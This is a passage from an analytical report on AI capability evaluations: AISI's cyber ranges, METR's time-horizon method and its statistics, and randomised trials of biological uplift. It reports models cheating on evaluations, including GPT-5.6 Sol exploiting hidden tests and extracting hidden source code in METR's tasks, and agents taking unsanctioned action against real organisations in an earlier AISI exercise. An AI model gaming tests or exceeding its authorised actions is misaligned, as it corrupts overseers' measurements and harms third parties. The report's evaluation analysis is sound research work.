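The router fault matters most for the claim that a model can carry out an entire attack, because the runs show what the models can do from inside the network but not whether they could have got in from outside. The NCSC had reviewed the design, but the fault was in the network as AISI built it, and AISI's own checks missed it. The fault alone cannot explain the successes, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, presumably with the same advantage. Real networks also have unnoticed mistakes. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test the next version from starting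 positions both outside and inside the network.

A fault like this also makes it harder to tell whether a model attacked the network or exploited a flaw in the test. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators have to check how a model succeeded as well as how often.

AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which probably made the task harder because the models, unlike a real attacker, could not look up documentation or download tools. In an earlier exercise with 122 runs on two ranges, AISI had left the internet on for that reason, and agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

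### How much ten or twelve runs can tell

With so few runs, luck strongly affects the score. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard one, gives a range of about 7% to 65%. These limits are the rates at which the result would become unlikely: there is a 2.5% chance of three or more successes if the true rate is about 7%, and the same chance of three or fewer if it is about 65%.

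A model with success rate *p* succeeds in all 12 runs with probability *p*¹², which is 2.5% when *p* is about 74%. The interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is therefore about 74% to 100%.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
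| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Mythos Preview's earlier checkpoint finished 3 of 10 runs and its later one finished 6 of 10. If the two checkpoints were equally good and finished nine of their twenty runs between them, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60%. The later checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not. Since it did better on both, there probably was an improvement, but these runs are too few to show whether its ability doubled or how much it improved.

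The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy is much clearer. If the models were equally good, the chance that all three failures would be Sol's would be 1 in 455, even if Sol had made only three attempts. The success rates do not distinguish the two Astra models, but the newer one typically needed little more than a third of the time and about 40% of the money.

These intervals apply to further runs on the same network. All 23 successful runs on Zero Energy attacked one network with one router fault, and if they all relied on the same weakness, they are closer to one discovery repeated 23 times than to 23 separate discoveries. The interval of 74–100% therefore does not estimate the share of company networks that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over. To estimate that, evaluators would need to test it on many different networks, ideally ones as varied as those of real companies.

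### CyScenarioBench

Irregular's CyScenarioBench is more varied, with ten long attack scenarios in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. Its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Irregular ran every scenario equally often, Astra succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts at those nine scenarios.

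GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on AISI's hardest range but failed about four times in ten on CyScenarioBench. The tests may differ in budget and scaffold as well as content, so neither result shows that the other is wrong. Still, the gap suggests that a model's success rate depends heavily on the target, and repeated runs on one network cannot measure that dependence. The CyScenarioBench failures are also consistent with a difference between single skills and whole attacks, because Astra had a perfect average on Irregular's separate network-attack challenges.

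AISI and Irregular both found GPT-6 Astra well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Their agreement makes it less likely that the improvement is specific to one test, although they have collaborated on other cyber research and know something of each other's methods. "Hardened" covers a wide range of defences, which may explain why their findings on hardened targets seem to conflict. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened. A network with some Windows protections turned off and nobody monitoring it could meet AISI's standard but not Irregular's.

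### A floor, and a warning

Diario TI reports that AISI describes its findings on Zero Energy as a lower bound. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than they showed, and that a human steering the agent could improve the results further. This can seem to conflict with the NCSC's warning against treating the result as proof of what the models could do against live organisations.

The two statements are compatible because a floor holds only for the conditions of the test. AISI's remark concerns how much ability the testers drew out of the models, and the NCSC's concerns how closely the target resembled a live organisation. GPT-6.2 Astra can take over at least this network, from this starting position, when nobody is monitoring the network. With a larger budget, it might do so faster and still get caught within an hour on another network.

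In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh called it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK enterprise networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters. Infosecurity Magazine also reports his observation that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. His assessment is a reasonable inference from Zero Energy and the agency's knowledge of real networks, but the share could be 1% or 40%, and results from a single range can't establish which.

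The caveat about safeguards may also soon matter less. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reach Astra-like cyber capabilities during 2027, since AISI has found them four to six months behind the frontier. A developer can't monitor or cut off people who run a model on their own machines, and those people can often train away its refusals. Once such models are available, results with safeguards off would be much closer to what an attacker can use.

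### What active defenders would change

Haigh also thinks defenders could detect attacks like these, but that detection helps only if they react in time. On Zero Energy, a security team would typically have had about 15 hours to stop GPT-6.2 Astra, and a little over five hours in the fastest run.

Defenders make a long attack less likely to succeed because a failed attempt can end it. In the invented attack with 32 steps, a model that could retry each failed step once succeeded 92% of the time. If half of all failed attempts alerted a team that then shut the attack down, the same model would succeed only 43% of the time. Irregular also found almost no difference in evasion skill between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, so gains on undefended ranges may overstate gains on defended ones.

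AISI has said that it wants future ranges to include active monitoring and real-time incident response. If a model repeatedly took over such a network while a competent team was free to respond, this would be the best evidence a simulation could give that models can break into live organisations. A success would be more impressive if the defenders knew an attack was coming, as they may in an exercise, and less impressive if they lacked the authority to disconnect machines. It would also matter whether the alert logs recorded no alarms, or dozens that the defenders couldn't act on before the model finished. In the second case, a company facing the same attack might need faster responses more than better detection.

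Repeated failure would be harder to interpret. When Mythos Preview first failed on Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. Similarly, a failure on a defended network is evidence about the defence only if the model can take over that network when no one is defending it. Evaluators could run the same model on the same network with and without a security team. If it succeeded in 12 of 12 runs without the team and in none of 12 with it, chance would be an implausible explanation, and the evaluators should be able to see in the logs where the team stopped it. They would also have to tell the model to avoid detection and let it practise doing so, because an easily detected attack might otherwise reflect poor elicitation.

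Even then, 12 failures in a row would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 6% would take about 60 consecutive failures. A low success rate is also less reassuring when attempts are cheap. At a rate of 5%, an attacker who tried 20 similar organisations would have a 64% chance of getting into at least one, for about $3,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. This assumes that the attempts are independent, that the attacker has a version of the model without safeguards, and that nobody cuts off the attacker's access after the first few failures.

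## Measuring autonomy by the length of tasks

A cyber range tests one kind of long task, but the autonomy claim is about long tasks in general. Testers therefore need a common scale for tasks as different as repairing a program and training a small AI model. METR uses the time each task would take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is based on this scale.

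### From timed people to a horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks. It reports that Time Horizon 1.1, the suite it introduced in January 2026, had 228 tasks, up from 170. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The tasks range from about a second of human work to more than 20 hours. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

METR then pays people to do the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (√(1 × 4)), while an ordinary average would be two and a half.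 When nobody has completed a task, METR usually relies on an estimate from a researcher or another expert.

Next, METR runs each model on the same tasks. Its staff test scaffolds on a small practice set, choose one, and then run the model six separate times on every task in the main set, within a limit on tokens and time. Each run passes or fails. Keyword searches and AI models flag runs in which the model may have cheated, staff look for more by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before METR finalizes the scores. Staff also check whether the model had enough tokens.

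Finally, METR fits a curve of success against human time. It groups closely similar tasks into families and gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

### The curve and a worked example

METR models a system's success rate on a task like this:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

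horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) on METR's older suite and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At 80%, the term 1/p − 1 is one quarter, so 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β). Solving this gives β = ln 4 ÷ ln(289/27), or about 0.58. The rest of the curve follows:

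| Success rate | Human time for the task |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |

On this curve, Opus 4.5 would succeed 19 times out of 20 only on tasks of two minutes or less. This 95% horizon is extrapolated from a fit that METR has since corrected. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure penalized large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. The mistake generally lowered 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of recent models, which the correction cut by up to 20%. With a steeper curve, the 95% horizon would probably have been longer than two minutes.

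Failing a few very easy tasks can also raise a model's 50% horizon, the headline number, because fitting those failures makes the curve shallower. As an experiment, METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The curve became steeper, which almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours, but lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9.

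Comparing a model's horizons at different success rates is risky. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models and concluded that the model mainly excelled at longer tasks. That may be true, but a main contributor to the original paper, writing for METR, warns that the two horizons are not fully independent estimates. Both come from one curve with two parameters, so better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

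### What a horizon is not

A five-hour horizon in METR's measurements refers to the difficulty of the task, not to how long a model works alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Completing many short tasks does not give a model a long horizon either. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

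The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew in advance which tasks were in the first group could delegate them with some confidence, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

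An eight-hour horizon is also not equivalent to a day of somebody's job, because METR's human times come from people new to the project. They are closer to what a new hire or a freelancer would need than to what an experienced employee would. Horizons also vary between fields. When METR applied the same method to other fields, it found similar horizons in maths but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for computer work that depends on reading the screen, partly because the models' visual perception was poor.

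METR's author adds that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating, especially when mistakes are costly or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over, because a model that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will take longer.

### Why the numbers are so uncertain

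METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

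The intervals widen as models get better because METR can't find the point where a model's success rate drops to one half without tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people eight hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The suite has so few long tasks that a handful of them can change the result. When METR excluded the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also good at this kind of optimisation work elsewhere. METR suspects the drop simply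 shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

The human times are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably ranked as such partly because their recorded times were too long, which would inflate the best models' horizons. But METR also ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, which would make horizons too short, because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with failed attempts included.

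| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Use another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | Down by 10–15% |
| Correct for noise in the human times | Perhaps down by 30%, though anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
| Include failed human attempts | Up by 28–47% |

METR thinks that the choice of tasks matters more than any of these analysis choices.

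The doubling time is much more stable than the horizons. It changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But if every recorded time were double the true time, every model's horizon would also be doubled, and the growth rate would stay the same.

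An error that affects only the longest tasks is more serious, and METR's author acknowledges that most of the longer tasks lack measured human times. Suppose the best horizon seems to grow a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, over several years. If the last measurement is double the true value, there were really nine doublings, and the doubling time is only about 11% longer than it seemed. But if the horizon seems to double every 3.6 months over a single year, the same error cuts the doublings from 3.3 to 2.3, and the true doubling time is more than five months. The long-run trend is therefore fairly secure, but claims of a recent acceleration are much easier to get wrong.

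AISI's cyber time horizons need similar care. They exclude AISI's cyber ranges, so they do not directly measure how well a model attacks a whole network. A token limit can also lower a model's horizon if the model runs out of tokens on the longest tasks. Once a model solves nearly all the longest tasks in any suite, testers can say only that its horizon is above a certain length.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

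METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run on its standard scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

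Sol's horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with these runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, as METR normally does | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

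Counting the runs in which Sol cheated as failures gives the most cautious estimate, because Sol might have been able to do those tasks honestly. Excluding the runs is fair only if the tasks on which Sol cheated resemble the rest. They did not, because the exclusion left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting the runs as successes gives the highest estimate, which measures how well Sol can pass tasks whether or not it cheats.

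METR's usual practice is the right one for assessing the claim that models can work without supervision, because an employer who receives a rigged result doesn't have the finished work and may not find out for some time. However, 11.3 hours may be too low as an estimate of the most that Sol could do.

Cheating also makes a capability score depend on a model's propensity to cheat. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A clearer instruction could therefore lengthen a model's measured horizon without making the model more capable.

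METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the published evaluation. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it also says readers shouldn't treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

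### The update of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 that supersede the earlier time horizons. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. They added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review.

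Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to figures from The Information reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The week is a round number, presumably measured at the usual 50% success rate. The lengths of the new tasks are estimates, so the earlier doubts about how long tasks take people still apply.

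A doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase each year. The long-run trend in the original paper, one doubling every six to seven months, is a three- or fourfold increase. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A working week is about 40 hours, so the new result is near the top of her range.

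However, the difference between a week on the new suite and Opus 4.6's 12 hours on the old one is not necessarily all due to better models, because the tasks also changed. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, the measured horizons of some unchanged models shifted. METR attributed this mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. A growth rate is only meaningful if all the models in the trend have attempted comparable tasks.

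The models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. METR had them design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

The second result is easier to interpret because it includes a human comparison. An experienced researcher's ideas for evaluations may also usually fail to impress colleagues, which would make the models' failure less striking. Even so, if models could do a week of research work in general, at least a few of their designs should have been worth using. Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist whose team had an agent publish an iPhone app, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

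### Criticisms of the method

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. One of his objections is that the tasks are unrealistic. He cites differences from real work that METR itself had listed: a program scores every task, nobody has to coordinate or compete with others, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks punish mistakes.

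METR accepts most of this. In the original study, models did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. METR's author defends the narrower conclusion that horizons show how fast models are improving at software and research tasks.

The remaining disagreement is over whether progress on clean tasks predicts progress on messy ones. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, although from very different starting levels. This is some evidence that the trend is not limited to software. It is weaker evidence that the trend extends to work such as choosing a research direction, where a program can't grade the answer.

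Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased group of METR's peers. METR concedes that top engineers would be faster than the people it hired. Using their times would shorten the measured length of every task, and therefore every horizon. The growth rate would not change unless the bias varied with task length. That could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check whether it did.

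Another objection is that human time may be a poor guide to difficulty. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but price did not predict whether models succeeded. METR's author still doesn't know why. If length does not predict success on some kind of work, a time horizon has no clear meaning for that work.

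Training also creates a bias, because developers improve their models by training them on problems that a computer can mark, and anything METR can score automatically could become such a problem. METR's author therefore thinks it is hard to build gradable tasks that do not overestimate real-world performance at all. Companies' own records also suggest that benchmarks overestimate it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts unaided success on research tasks of two to four hours at 46%. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones.

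### Growing autonomy or growing skill at checkable tasks

We would expect the 50% horizon on automatically scored tasks to rise if models were becoming more autonomous, but also if developers were only getting better at training models on work that a computer can mark. Other results would help to tell these explanations apart.

| What testers measure | Result that points to growing autonomy | Result that points only to growing skill at checkable tasks |
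|---|---|---|
| The same work, marked by a program and by experts | Both marks rise | The program's marks rise and the experts' do not |
| Judgement-heavy research tasks | METR's staff start to use evaluations that models designed | Horizons keep doubling and the designs are still useless |
| Reliability | The length of task that models complete 95% of the time also grows | The 50% horizon grows alone |
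| Human help | Total time spent on corrections falls | Corrections become rarer, but each takes much longer |
| Cheating | The horizon is long even when cheating counts as failure | The gains disappear when cheating counts as failure |

Experts' marks on the same work may be the most useful of these. METR has already found a gap between the two ways of marking, and could repeat the comparison on each new generation of models to see whether the gap closes. It would not need to agree with its critics on how realistic the tasks are, because both marks would apply to the same work.

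High reliability is harder to measure. An author at METR thinks that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 very diverse tasks in each band of task length. Even then, a model that failed once in 100 attempts would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

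METR has also tried a measure without a pass mark, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which AI and human researchers get the same improvement for their money, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains. AI is better value on smaller budgets and humans on larger ones. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors need roughly 16 hours to make training 1% faster, and they spend much of that time on ideas that don't work. The cost is about $2,500, although METR considers that figure very uncertain.

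Six models started from a highly optimised version and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original.

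The speedrun is still limited to work that can be checked automatically, since a program can time the training. But the model must decide what to try, and to keep making progress as spending reached $10,000 or $100,000, it would have to keep finding good ideas after the obvious ones had run out. Such progress would be better evidence of autonomy than another doubling in the length of tasks whose goals are already written down.

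## Randomised trials of biological assistance

A time horizon measures what a model can do alone. The biological misuse claim is about uplift, so researchers have to compare people who work with a model to similar people who work without one.

### The comparison group

A randomised trial tests whether a chatbot helps novices with a laboratory task by comparing those who can use it with a control group that has all the same resources except the chatbot. Without the controls, a 30% completion rate among chatbot users wouldn't show that the chatbot helped, because 30% might also have finished with a search engine and some videos. Because chance decides who joins which group, skilled and motivated people are equally likely to end up in either, and a large difference in results is hard to explain except by the chatbot.

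The interpretation of a trial's result depends on what the control group was allowed to use. Most biology trials give controls the internet without AI, which suits testing whether language models in general have made misuse easier. A developer releasing another model may ask only whether it adds to the help that existing models give. Reflection AI ran a small trial in which novices had five hours to write plans, and compared its open-weight model Beam with Kimi K3, which was already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that Beam gave no material uplift. The result would have been the same if both models had helped the novices a great deal, because it measures only what Beam adds to existing models.

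### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory trial so far comes from Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

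Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. They could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific databases, and could read forums but not post on them. Neither group could email or message anyone for help. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

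Together, the tasks used harmless materials to model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Three tasks formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

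The main measure, which Active Site registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. It was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without (P = 0.759). The P value means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
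| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest sign of a benefit is in cell culture, where more of the AI group succeeded, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of the AI group succeeded compared with 62.5% of the other group (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one result like this is weak evidence. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

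The main result depends on only nine people who completed all three core tasks, four in the AI group and five in the internet group. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the others, about 1% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual figure was several times higher, partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, and perhaps also because a few able participants did well at everything.

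Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, and it covers an average task, whereas the main measure covered the whole sequence. The estimate is a reasonable best guess, but the interval includes both mild harm and more than a doubling of success.

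Most experts had expected AI to help much more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people for predictions before the results were known.

| | Predicted with AI | Predicted with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts | 16% | 8% |
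| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, even for the group without AI. They may have forgotten how hard these techniques are for beginners, although only 17 virologists took part.

### What the trial could have detected

A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will find an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose that AI truly doubles the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, and that each group has 77 people. If researchers repeated the trial many times, the measured difference would vary around 6.6 percentage points with a standard error of

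√(0.066 × 0.934/77 + 0.132 × 0.868/77) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 points.

The true difference is then about 1.38 standard errors. A conventional two-sided test counts a difference as significant from 1.96 standard errors, so the trial would need 0.58 standard errors of good luck. That happens about 28% of the time. The same calculation for other effects gives:

| True success rate with AI | Compared with 6.6% | Chance of a significant result |
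|---|---|---|
| 9.4% | 1.4 times | about 9% |
| 13.2% | 2 times | about 28% |
| 19.8% | 3 times | about 69% |
| 22% | 3.3 times | about 80% |
| 27% | 4.1 times | about 94% |

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. This raises the chance of detecting a doubling to about 40%, and a tripling to about 79%. Their calculation, for a doubling and a tripling of the *odds*, gives 36% and 73%. By either calculation, the trial would probably have missed a doubling, and would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as the Bayesian estimate of 1.4 times.

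The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than the pilots had suggested. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed about 320 people per group.

The counts are more informative than the lack of statistical significance. Four successes in 77 and five in 76 are about 2.6 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the success rate, and about 7 times as likely as if it triples it, using the control success rate that best fits the data under each hypothesis. Someone who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should now give the doubling a probability of about 28%. The same calculation for a tripling gives about 12%. The trial is good evidence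 against the very large effect that many experts predicted, but a moderate effect remains quite possible.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller laboratory trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience were given a three-day task of getting harmless bacteria to make a protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

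Three of the five participants with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to finish anyway, a split at least this favourable to AI would happen by chance about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the control group, although the successes it describes add up to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the final scores partly reflect that help.

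The pilot is more useful for what it shows about design. An earlier version used a ChatGPT interface with voice and video, which participants found distracting. It also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. o1 did not have this problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that almost nobody in the control group should be able to complete the task, because otherwise there is no room to see an improvement. The drawback, as the Active Site trial shows, is that when hardly anyone in either group succeeds, even a doubling means only a few more successes. A very hard task works for detecting dramatic effects, but a task that perhaps a third of controls can finish is better for measuring moderate ones.

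They also think that uplift studies should drop formal significance tests and record in detail how people use the AI and where they fail. Such records are useful, as a later reanalysis of the Active Site data showed. But safety decisions need at least a rough estimate of how often AI changes the outcome, and detailed records of ten people can't provide one.

### Computer-based tasks and written plans

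The gains are much larger when novices work only at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts took four of the sets without AI, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

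The overall gain is too large to be due to chance, but the more detailed results are less certain. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Alternating cancels out differences in ability, but it is not random assignment, and ten people is a small sample to generalise from. Another 47 people, with scientific training and programming experience, did the long tasks, usually one each. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so comparing novices with them may overstate how well the novices did. For one long task, the researchers gave every novice the key scientific paper, so the result probably understates how useful AI would be to someone who had to find the paper.

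The models often did better alone than when novices used them. The novices evidently did not always recognise or use a model's best answer, so the measured gain understates the models' capability. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed.

Developers have run similar trials of written plans. In early 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. The model improved accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic has reported larger effects for newer models. Biologists with PhDs did 1.97 times as well on a virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. Anthropic described a 2026 trial with 33 participants when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview. Expert biologists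 using Anthropic's models earned about 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. The graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

These trials are quick enough to run before a release, unlike the laboratory trials, but the developer usually designs the task, recruits the participants and reports the result. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. The marks are also hard to translate into risk, because a plan marked 64% may be no more likely to work than one marked 37% if both contain a mistake that would ruin the experiment.

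### Why written and laboratory results diverge

The obvious explanation for the null result in the laboratory is that the work needs practised physical skills, which text does not supply. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares this result with the large gains on computer tasks and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The Active Site participants' views fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

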